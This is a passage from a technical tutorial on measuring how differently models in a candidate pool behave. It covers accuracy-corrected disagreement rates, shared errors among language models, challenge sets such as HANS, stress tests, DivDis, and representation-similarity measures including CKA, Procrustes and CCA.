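The table below compares the two invented pairs. In the first three rows, a higher value means the models differ more, and in the last two it means they are more similar.

| Measure | Pair with 90% accuracy | Pair with 60% accuracy |
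|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 13% | 52% |
| Disagreement divided by error rate | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Position between lowest and highest possible disagreement | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Error consistency (kappa) | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| CAPA, from chosen answers only | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The choice of correction also affects conclusions about real models. The disagreement rate of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 models rose from 16 percent on ImageNet to 51 percent on ObjectNet, while their accuracy fell from 76 to 26 percent. Dividing the disagreement rate by the error rate gives 0.67 on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet, which suggests that the models are about equally diverse on both sets. The formula 1 − D/D₀ gives about 0.62 and 0.45, which suggests that they are less alike on ObjectNet's shifted images. The results differ because dividing by the error rate does not account for how often unrelated models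 of the same accuracy would disagree, which is on about 93 percent of images when accuracy is 26 percent.

The choice of measure matters much less within a pool of equally accurate models tested on the same inputs. The error rate and the chance level are then nearly the same for every pair, so dividing by either one barely changes how the pairs rank. The raw disagreement rate is enough in this case, and it is the easiest to explain. A correction is necessary when comparing pools of different accuracy, or the same pool on in-distribution and shifted inputs.

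### Comparing full probabilities

If only labels are compared, two models that assign "cow" probabilities of 51 and 99 percent count as identical, while two that assign it 51 and 49 percent count as different. This matters if the developer plans to average the models' probabilities or send uncertain cases to a person.

Klabunde and colleagues describe several measures that use the full probabilities. The most direct one adds up the absolute differences between two models' probabilities on each input, halves the sum, and averages the results over all inputs. It gives 0.48 for the pair of models at 51 and 99 percent and 0.02 for the pair at 51 and 49 percent.

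Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the two probability distributions and measures how far each one is from that average. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical outputs to about 0.69 for outputs with nothing in common. The two cases have divergences of 0.19 and 0.0002.

Surrogate churn lies between these measures and the disagreement rate. It divides each model's probabilities by that model's highest one, raises the results to a power α, and compares them as the first measure does. With α = 1, the two cases score 0.48 and 0.04. With α = 100, they score 0.01 and 0.98, close to the 0 and 1 that comparing labels would give.

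These measures also work on inputs for which no label is correct, where accuracy is undefined. Fort and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to classifiers trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The divergence was 0.384 among five classifiers from separate random starts and 0.153 among five versions from a single training run.

Accuracy also affects divergences computed from probabilities. Goel and colleagues point out that accurate models put most of their probability on the correct answer, so the divergence between them is low for the same reason that their disagreement rate is low. They describe finding a correction that keeps the mathematical advantages of Jensen-Shannon divergence as an open problem. Superficial differences in confidence can also raise the divergence. If one model is consistently more confident than another but ranks all the labels in the same order,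 the divergence between them is positive even though they always predict the same label.

### Making free-text answers comparable

All of these measures assume that the models choose from the same set of labels. A language model that writes "12 km" and one that writes "twelve kilometers" agree, but a program that compares the two strings would count a disagreement, so the developer first has to convert the replies to a common form.

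For questions with a short answer, this means asking for the answer in a fixed format, extracting it, and standardizing spelling, numbers and units. Goel and colleagues suggest a version of CAPA for such answers, in which the observed agreement is the share of questions on which the two models' answers match exactly. The expected agreement is the product of the two accuracies, because unrelated models would almost never give the same wrong answer. If two models are each right 70 percent of the time and their answers match on 60 percent of the questions, the score is (0.60 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.22.

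To compare longer replies, someone has to reduce each one to a category that matters for the task, such as whether the model refused a request. The measured diversity then covers only that category, so two refusals count as the same even if they differ in every other respect. Goel and colleagues restricted their measurements to multiple-choice questions because existing methods for scoring free text are sensitive to wording and style.

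Kim and colleagues found that a language model used to mark replies as right or wrong tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and so overrates models less accurate than itself. If two candidates and this judge all make the same mistake, the judge marks both candidates right, and the two-by-two table then counts a double fault as an input that both models got right. The count is therefore most likely to miss the errors that are most widely shared in the pool. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known correct answers.

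### How much of a diversity score is accuracy

Kim's 2026 audit shows how strongly accuracy affects these measures. Kim took 30 language models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and formed all 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four models. For each group, Kim calculated five diversity measures and the voting gain, which is the accuracy of a majority vote minus that of the group's best member.

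Three of the measures come from the two-by-two table: the split-error rate (which Kim calls disagreement), the double-fault rate, and their sum, which is the share of inputs on which at least one of the two models is wrong. The fourth, the Jaccard overlap, is the double-fault rate divided by that sum. The fifth, focal diversity, is based on how many other members of the group fail when each model fails. For groups larger than two, Kim averaged the first four over all pairs.

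Kim then ranked the groups of three by each measure and calculated how much of the variation in rank was explained by the accuracy of the best member and the average accuracy of the group together. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, a second multiple-choice test on which Kim used 29 of the models.

| Measure | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of a pair wrong | 98.9% | 98.5% |
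| Split-error rate | 92.2% | 88.5% |
| Double-fault rate | 85.7% | 83.8% |
| Jaccard overlap | 56.4% | 42.7% |
| Focal diversity | 45.2% | 23.0% |

Accuracy explained between 84 and 99 percent of the rank variance of the first three. Ranking these groups by the split-error rate would mostly order them from most to least accurate.

Diversity can even appear to harm voting if the measure isn't corrected for accuracy. In the uncorrected results, groups with more split errors gained less from voting (a rank correlation of −0.67), and groups whose errors overlapped more gained more (+0.54). A more plausible explanation is that a weak member gives a group many split errors and also pulls the vote's accuracy below that of the best member.

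When Kim held the best and average accuracy constant, the correlation for split errors changed sign, to +0.29. The correlation for at least one model being wrong rose from −0.65 to +0.34, but it fell to +0.09 with a more flexible correction and disappeared in a smaller pool of 16 models. Focal diversity had almost no remaining correlation with the gain in groups of three (+0.05) and a weak negative one in groups of four (−0.14). Only the double-fault rate kept a stable correlation, at −0.45 before the correction and −0.43 after, and it stayed negative under every correction Kim tried and on both tests. This makes sense because a vote of three fails as soon as two members make the same mistake. The share of questions that all three members got wrong had a much weaker correlation with the gain (−0.10).

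The link was negative in all of Kim's main checks, but its size varied from −0.18 to −0.57, and it was close to zero in a pool of nine models from Chinese developers. It was much weaker on hard questions than on easy ones. The double-fault rate is also of little use for choosing a group. When Kim used the rate on half of the questions to predict which votes would win on the other half, it ranked a winning group above a losing one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

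The audit is a single-author preprint that covers only multiple-choice tests and simple majority votes, and Kim describes the analysis as exploratory. The models' accuracies on MMLU-Pro also ranged from 49 to 85 percent, so accuracy had much more room to dominate than it would in a pool of equally accurate reruns.

At a fixed mean accuracy, the double-fault rate and the split-error rate determine each other, so the result also doesn't show that the double-fault rate contains information the split-error rate lacks. Kim points out this identity and explains that the two corrected correlations differ in size only because the analysis used ranks, which don't preserve it. In a pool screened to a narrow range of accuracy, choosing pairs with few double faults selects nearly the same pairs as choosing those with many split errors.

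### Shared errors among language models

Accuracy dominates these measures partly because language models tend to fail together. If their errors were independent, groups with the same accuracy would differ only by chance in how often they failed together, but actual overlap is far above the level expected from independent errors. Kim and colleagues (2025, a different Kim) measured overlap as how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For the invented pairs above, this share is 75 percent (30 of 40 questions) and 40 percent (80 of 200). The measure is less sensitive to accuracy than the disagreement rate because it leaves out every question that either model got right. For the same reason, it uses little data when models are very accurate. Two models with 99 percent accuracy can both be wrong on at most 10 of 1,000 questions.

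Besides the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, Kim and colleagues examined 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of its questions had ten options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same wrong answer 12.7 percent of the time if they chose at random. On average they did so 42.3 percent of the time, and every pair was above the chance level. Outside multiple-choice tests, when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

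The link between accuracy and shared errors held after Kim and colleagues accounted for which company made each model. When two models from different companies both get a Helm question wrong, the regression predicts that they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. A shared company added only about 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company about 7, and a shared base architecture about 8. The Helm analysis left out architecture because many of those models are proprietary, so part of the apparent effect of accuracy there may come from unpublished similarities in design.

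Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. If the key is wrong, models that answer correctly will all give the same answer and be marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of accurate models' errors. Goel and colleagues applied a different measure, CAPA, to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity still rose with accuracy, but it was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't account for the trend.

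Some models overlap so much that adding the second to a pool is almost redundant. Two Llama models on Helm, one of which extends the other's design to images, chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got roughly 22 percent of questions wrong, and on those questions they chose the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that these two models are related, so a developer who chose models from different companies to get a varied pool could easily have included both.

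## Testing the models on challenge sets

A challenge set can show whether a model relies on a feature that someone already suspects, which a disagreement rate can't. The builder finds two features that coincide in the training data, collects or constructs inputs that have one without the other (such as a cow in the desert), and labels them by the feature that should decide the answer. A model that uses the other feature will get most of them wrong.

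### How a challenge item works

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. Many models for this task learn from MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 training pairs, each labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*). The correct label was "entailment" for 2,158 of them and something else for only 261. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation. Because pairs with full word overlap are usually entailments, a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap loses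 very little held-out accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues built the challenge set HANS to separate the two. In one item, the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor". Both sentences contain the same words, which suggests entailment, but the subject and object are swapped, so the premise does not entail the hypothesis. A model that answers "entailment" has ignored who visited whom. A single wrong answer could be an accident, so HANS contains 1,000 pairs of this form with different nouns and verbs.

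HANS also needs items on which word overlap gives the right answer. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor". Without such items, a model that never answered "entailment" would get a perfect score. The table shows how four simple strategies would score on the two kinds of item.

| Strategy | Overlap gives the right label | Overlap gives the wrong label | Average |
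|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the syntax | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow word overlap | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Never answer "entailment" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Guess between the two labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Word overlap is one of three shortcuts that HANS covers. The second is to assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so that "The judges heard the actors resigned" would entail "The judges heard the actors". The third is to assume that it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, so that "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" would entail "The actor slept". For each shortcut, HANS has five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template has 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000.

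A model could also fail these items for reasons unrelated to the shortcuts, and McCoy and colleagues tried to rule out some of those reasons. They chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of each verb, so that an absurd sentence would not give the answer away. Where an item depended on a particular use of a verb, they required at least 50 examples of that use in the MNLI training data. They also tested people on a sample of the pairs, and three linguists averaged 97 percent accuracy. Online workers averaged 76 percent, but their accuracy was about the same on both labels (75 and 77 percent), so they were probably not following the shortcuts.

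The four models McCoy and colleagues tested were almost always right when the shortcut gave the correct label. When it gave the wrong label, most of their scores were below 10 percent, although guessing would score 50 percent. A score near zero is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a score near 50 percent, because a model can only be wrong that consistently if it is following some rule.

### One hundred models that differ only in seed

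HANS can also show whether models from one pipeline use different features. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

On ordinary data the 100 models were nearly interchangeable. Their accuracy on 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and all were wrong on 526. Their scores on HANS were as follows.

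| HANS category | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, right label | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 point |
| Unbroken run of words, right label | 98% | 100% | 99% | under 1 point |
| Grammatical unit, right label | 96% | 100% | 99% | 1 point |
| Word overlap, wrong label | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Unbroken run of words, wrong label | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
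| Grammatical unit, wrong label | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

Most of the variation is in the category where word overlap gives the wrong label. Accuracy there ranged from 0 to 66 percent on items that swap the subject and object, and from 4 to 76 percent on items such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" paired with "The doctors saw the manager".

The seed must have affected how the models distinguish items on which overlap gives the right label from items on which it gives the wrong one. A general tendency to answer "non-entailment" more often can't explain the differences between the models. A model that reached 55 percent by giving that answer at random would have mislabeled about half of the items on which overlap gives the right label, but every model scored at least 93 percent on those.

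Even so, no model in the pool handles these HANS sentences well. The best score in the most variable category is only slightly above guessing. On passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers", no model scored above 4 percent. Choosing carefully among the 100 models would therefore reduce the weakness in the most variable category, but not the weakness on passive sentences, which they all share.

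### Stress tests in vision, language and medicine

The 100 models all started from the same pretrained copy of BERT, and they cover only one task. D'Amour and colleagues extended the approach to several fields, including pools with different pretraining seeds. They use the term "stress test" for three kinds of evaluation. One splits an existing test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types. Another uses data that differ from the training data in a specific way. The third changes individual inputs in a way that should not affect the answer and checks whether the output changes.

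The vision pools were fifty ResNet-50 classifiers and thirty copies of BiT, a much larger classifier. The BiT copies shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across models in parentheses. The middle four rows use the ordinary ImageNet test images after a strong artificial distortion.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
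|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pixelation separated the ResNet-50 models most, with a standard deviation more than twenty times that on unaltered images. Contrast separated the BiT models most. Testing only brightness would have made both pools look nearly uniform.

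Models' scores on one distortion also correlated only weakly with their scores on others and with their ordinary accuracy, and all the confidence intervals included zero. With only 50 and 30 models, these intervals are wide, so moderate correlations remain possible.

In their language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy on MNLI with twenty seeds. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI data stayed between 83.4 and 84.4 percent, while stress-test scores varied with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. The rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, so picking the model with the best MNLI score would hardly have helped to find one that did well on HANS. MNLI accuracy predicted scores on some other tests better, with correlations of about 0.4 for sentences with spelling errors.

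One of the other tests, like HANS, targets word overlap. It reduces the overlap between premise and hypothesis by adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Across the 100 models, scores on this test and on HANS had a rank correlation of only about 0.2, so even two challenge sets for the same shortcut can rank a pool quite differently.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested for gender stereotypes in models that rate how similar two sentences are. They compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and repeated this for many professions. For each model, they correlated the difference between the two ratings with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across 100 models whose ordinary scores were all between 0.87 and 0.90.

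The medical pools were smaller. One had ten models for detecting eye disease in retinal images, which differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

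In a third medical experiment, D'Amour and colleagues altered the hospital records that fifteen models used to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. This made the models' scores lower and more spread out. When two models that differed only in seed changed their decisions, they mostly did so for different patients or at different times. A sound model might also have changed some of its predictions, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests carry some medical information.

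These experiments are from 2019 and 2020, so we can't use their error rates to judge current systems. The seed still mattered in newer pools, such as the fine-tuned models of Fraser and colleagues (2025) and Yang and Park (2026). Both of these newer studies used small models, so we don't know from them how much the largest current language models would vary.

### Scoring a pool

The first step is to write down the score each suspected feature would produce in each category, as in the table of strategies above. Without those predictions, it is easy to invent an explanation for any set of scores.

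The developer should then score every candidate separately in each category and compare the resulting profiles of scores, because models with the same average can have very different scores in individual categories. Suppose one model gets 10 percent of the items with swapped subjects and objects right and 60 percent of another type of item, while a second model has the reverse scores. Both average 35 percent, but they differ by 50 points in each category. The mean absolute difference across categories is a simple measure of the distance between two profiles.

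Some spread in scores would appear even if no model were better than another. To estimate how much, one can randomly reassign which models were right on each input, keeping the number of correct models the same. Repeating this many times shows how much the scores would vary if errors fell on the models at random. D'Amour and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for ResNet-50. Random errors would produce as much spread as they observed on ObjectNet only 0.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for ordinary images. The ObjectNet differences are therefore probably real, though small.

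The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy would overstate this noise, because the models all answer the same inputs. Suppose ten models take a 400-item test. All ten are right on 200 items, all are wrong on 100, and half are right on each of the remaining 100. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points at their average accuracy of 62.5 percent. But only the answers to the last 100 items differ between models, and shuffling those answers gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

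Small categories need a further check because scores on few inputs vary more. For their ten skin-disease classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the patients' skin types and recalculated how much accuracy varied within each group. The variation within skin type IV was larger than in most of the shuffled groups (p = 0.03), but within types II, III and V it was not unusual. With four groups, at least one result this extreme would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time, so the finding is only suggestive. With thirty categories, as in HANS, one or two would fall below p = 0.05 by chance.

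Adding more items from one template makes the score for that template more precise, but it doesn't show how a model would do on other templates. On the items where word overlap points to the wrong label, the 100 BERT models averaged 45 percent for one template and 1 percent for another. The category average therefore depends heavily on which five templates the builders wrote, and a developer who wants to generalize beyond them needs more templates.

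### How challenge sets fail

The main weakness of a challenge set is that its builder has to guess the failure in advance. If nobody suspects that a model uses the time of day in hospital records, nobody will test for it. D'Amour and colleagues say that designing tests with good coverage is a major challenge and requires knowledge of the application. They suggest building tests for each application instead of relying on standard benchmarks.

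A challenge set can also be too hard or too easy to separate the candidates. All 100 BERT models failed almost every passive item, so a set made up only of those items would have shown little diversity. Items that nearly every model gets right have the same problem. It helps to include items of varying difficulty and to compare the models' probabilities as well as their labels.

Good results on one kind of shifted input may not carry over to another. Tartaglini and colleagues trained some of their same-different models on pairs of colored and textured shapes, in which the color, texture and outline either all matched or all differed. One type of network scored 100 percent on photographs of real objects but 50 percent, no better than guessing, on plain outlines (medians over five seeds). Testing only on the photographs could have suggested that the models had learned a general idea of sameness.

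Public challenge sets can also end up in training data. HANS and the code for generating it are on GitHub, so a language model trained on web text may have been trained on them. In the original HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs with the same structure as HANS to the MNLI training data. BERT then did very well on HANS, while its MNLI accuracy rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. A model's MNLI accuracy would therefore not show whether it had been trained on the challenge set.

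Adding such items to the training data doesn't necessarily teach a model the underlying rule. When McCoy and colleagues left out some types of item, BERT handled some of the omitted types well but scored 0 percent on passive sentences where the correct answer was "entailment". The added data still contained many passive sentences labeled "non-entailment", so BERT had probably learned to associate passives with that label.

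Leakage can distort measured diversity in either direction. If every candidate has seen the set, they may all score well and look alike. If only some have, the set may separate models by their training data rather than by how they would behave in deployment. Keeping the items private avoids both problems, and templates make it easy to generate new items.

### When nobody has a hypothesis

If no one has a specific failure in mind, the developer can look for one by running the candidates on unlabeled inputs from the expected deployment. The developer then collects the inputs on which the candidates disagree and has someone label a sample of them.

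Comparing models on inputs where they disagree takes far fewer labels than comparing them on random inputs. Suppose two models for a yes-or-no task disagree on 2 percent of inputs, and the better one is right on 70 percent of those. Their accuracies then differ by only 0.8 percentage points. If someone labels 30 of the disagreements, chosen at random, there is about a 98 percent chance that the better model gets more of them right. If the 30 inputs are instead chosen at random from the whole collection, there is a 55 percent chance that the two models agree on all of them.

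Looking at the disagreements may also suggest a hypothesis. If most of them come from one hospital or show one unusual background, the developer can build a challenge set around that feature. However, the labels can only be used to compare the candidates, not to measure how often all the models are wrong together.

Lee and colleagues combine this kind of labeling with training that makes the candidates disagree. Their method, DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate"), trains one neural network with several output layers, or heads, each of which acts as a separate model. Every head learns to predict the training labels, while a penalty pushes the heads' predictions on unlabeled deployment inputs toward statistical independence.

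The penalty is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is zero when one head's label gives no information about the other's. Unlike a penalty on agreement, it also discourages a head from reversing another's answers, because a reversal has as much mutual information as an exact copy. An optional second penalty prevents a head from giving the same label to nearly every deployment input. After training, DivDis ranks the unlabeled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, someone labels the top few, and the developer keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels.

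"Diversify and Disambiguate" tests its method, DivDis, on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. DivDis reached 82.4 percent accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8 percent, and using labels to choose between two independently trained models raised this only to 36.0 percent. Labeling the examples on which models disagree therefore helps little if the pool contains no good model.

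DivDis also did well on Camelyon17 tissue images from a hospital absent from the labeled training data. Its accuracy was 90.4 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for the best of five other methods that used unlabeled images.

DivDis did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where it reached 55.0 percent accuracy on the worst-performing group. Competing methods reached up to 81.1 percent when their developers used group labels to tune the settings, but no more than 40.6 percent without them.

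Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on chest X-rays, with a smaller gain. Many of the images that show a collapsed lung also show the drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain. For patients without a drain, the probability of ranking a diseased image above a healthy one rose from 0.717 to 0.737. Half of the unlabeled images in this test showed a drain, and someone had to know about the drain to select that mix. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can find a failure nobody suspected.

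The number of heads matters too. On four-picture collages like those Teney and colleagues used, two heads could not cover all four pictures. Four heads did better, but for the hardest picture the best head was right only 53.4 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent for a model trained directly on that picture. In practice, a developer won't know how many such features the data contain.

Sixteen labels won't always be enough either. Lee and colleagues prove that with N heads, m randomly chosen labels suffice to find the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, where

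m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For two heads and a 95 percent chance of success, this gives about 35 labels if the error rates differ by 50 percentage points, but about 880 if they differ by 10. The formula is conservative, and labeling only disagreements takes fewer. But the inputs with the largest disagreement may all come from one unusual group, and the head that does best on them may not be the best overall. A random sample of the disagreements avoids this bias.

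DivDis needs unlabeled data that includes inputs on which the relevant features predict different labels. It also can't produce a head that ignores a misleading feature, such as the ink marks around skin lesions, when doing so would raise the training loss, because every head has to fit the training labels.

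## Comparing the models' internal representations

Disagreement rates and challenge sets both depend on the models' final answers. A developer can also compare two models' internal representations (the matrices of activations at one layer of each model) by running the same inputs through both and calculating how similar the matrices are. This requires no labels and no prior guess about which feature a model relies on, but the result depends heavily on how similarity is defined.

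### Why units can't be matched one by one

Subtracting one matrix from the other is meaningless for most pairs of models. If unit 7 responds to horns in one network, unit 212 may do so in a network trained from another seed, or the response may be spread across ten units. The two layers may also have different numbers of units.

Every measure therefore treats some changes to the activations as irrelevant. Four kinds matter most:

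- Reordering puts the units in a different order.
- Rotation replaces the units with perpendicular mixtures of them, which preserves all distances and angles between inputs. Mirror images count as rotations here.
- Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number.
- An invertible linear map mixes and stretches the units in any way that another linear map can undo. It includes the other three as special cases.

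Hardly anyone objects to ignoring the order of the units, because it is usually arbitrary. Ignoring invertible linear maps is more controversial. The next layer of a network multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W, and replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W gives the same result, so one could argue that X and XA are equivalent. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object that the two are not equivalent during training. At least in linear models, training learns fastest along the directions in which the activations vary most, so stretching a direction changes what the network learns. They also found that networks with different starting weights develop similar directions of largest variance, which suggests that the relative amounts of variance carry information. They recommend a similarity score that ignores rotation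 and uniform scaling but not stretching.

Even rotation matters in some cases. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations whose axes have a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark".

### Linear CKA step by step

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching units by comparing pairs of inputs instead. If two photographs have similar activations in one model, CKA measures whether they also have similar activations in the other. Let X and Y be the two representations, each with n rows, one per input. The linear version, which is the most common, takes three steps:

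1. Center both matrices by subtracting each unit's mean over all inputs.
2. Within each model, take the dot product of every input's activations with every other input's (multiply them unit by unit and add up the products). This gives two n × n similarity matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
3. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the two matrices:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

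As an example, take four photographs and two invented models with two units each.

| Photograph | Model A, raw | Model A, centered | Model B, raw | Model B, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 7, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 7 | 1, 3 |
| Cow on sand | 7, 1 | 3, −1 | 3, 1 | 1, −3 |
| Camel on grass | 1, 3 | −3, 1 | 1, 7 | −1, 3 |
| Camel on sand | 1, 1 | −3, −1 | 1, 1 | −1, −3 |

In both models, the first unit responds to the animal and the second to the ground. Model A responds three times as strongly to the animal as to the ground, and the reverse is true of model B.

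For the cow on grass, the row of K is (10, 8, −8, −10) and the row of L is (10, −8, 8, −10). In model A this photograph is similar to the cow on sand, but in model B it is similar to the camel on grass. The products of matching entries add up to 100 − 64 − 64 + 100 = 72, and the squares add up to 328 for each model. The other three rows give the same sums, so CKA is (4 × 72)/(4 × 328), or 0.22.

Two identical representations score 1. Reordering a model's units or rotating its activations doesn't change its similarity matrix, and the division in step 3 cancels uniform scaling. The layers can have different widths because K and L are both n × n. CKA gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more, so two models can differ in a low-variance direction and still score close to 1.

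Another version replaces the dot products with an RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs' activations. If σ is small, only pairs of inputs whose activations are close together affect the score.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance does match the units, but only after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. The distance is whatever difference remains:

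d = min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*)

The minimum is over all rotations Q. ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared activations, and ‖XᵀY‖* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main directions.

Shifting or rescaling the activations changes the raw distance, so it is best to first center both representations and divide each by its size, ‖X‖ or ‖Y‖. In the example, ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are both 40, and ‖XᵀY‖* is 24. The normalized distance is √(2 − 2 × 24/40), or 0.89, on a scale from 0 to 1.41.

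Unlike CKA, Procrustes is a true distance, so two models that are each within 0.1 of a third can't be more than 0.2 apart. This helps when sorting a pool into groups. When two layers differ in width, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) adds columns of zeros to the narrower one.

Procrustes is unreliable when there are far more units than inputs. Random activation vectors are then nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so some rotation will fit almost any set of them onto any other. Wu and colleagues guard against this by finding the rotation on some of the inputs and scoring it on the rest.

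### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares linear combinations of units, and any combination is allowed. It first finds the pair of combinations, one from each model, whose values correlate most strongly over the inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. The score is the mean of these correlations or of their squares.

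Models A and B have a CCA score of 1, because dividing A's animal response by three and multiplying its ground response by three turns A into B. Both models therefore contain the same information, and a newly trained final layer could extract the animal from either. CKA's score is only 0.22 because the two models arrange the four photographs very differently. Which score is more useful depends on whether the question is about the information the models contain or how they arrange it.

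CCA fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Linear combinations of that many independent units can reproduce any pattern of values across the inputs, so every correlation is 1. Kornblith and colleagues prove that this problem affects every similarity measure that is unchanged by any invertible linear map. Scores are inflated even with fewer units. For example, on 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers of 500 units each have a mean squared correlation of about 0.5.

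Two variants of CCA reduce the influence of minor directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping 99 percent of the total variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) takes a weighted mean of the correlations, Σ αᵢρᵢ, where αᵢ is larger if the i-th combination is more strongly related to the original units of one of the models.

Suppose a model C responds to the animal with strength 1 and to something unrelated to either the animal or the ground with strength 3. The correlations between A and C are 1 and 0, so ordinary CCA gives 0.5. PWCCA gives 0.75 with A's weights, because A responds mostly to the animal, but 0.25 with C's weights. PWCCA's result therefore depends on which model supplies the weights, and rotating the units can also change it.

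Kornblith and colleagues tested these measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3 percent of the time, while the versions of CCA did so between 1.4 and 15.1 percent of the time. All the measures passed a similar test on transformers, whose layers have the same width, so differences in width probably explain part of CCA's failure. The test shows that CKA can recognize corresponding layers in separate runs, but not that it can detect the differences between runs that matter in a candidate pool.

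### Nearest-neighbor overlap

Nearest-neighbor overlap compares two models using only the inputs that lie closest to each other in each model. For each input, one lists its k nearest neighbors in each model, usually by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors), and calculates the share that appears in both lists. The score is the average share over all inputs. Some researchers instead divide the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct inputs on the two lists, which gives the Jaccard similarity. If two lists of ten share five inputs, the overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

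With k = 1, the overlap between models A and B is zero. The nearest neighbor of the cow on grass is the other cow in model A and the other grass photograph in model B.

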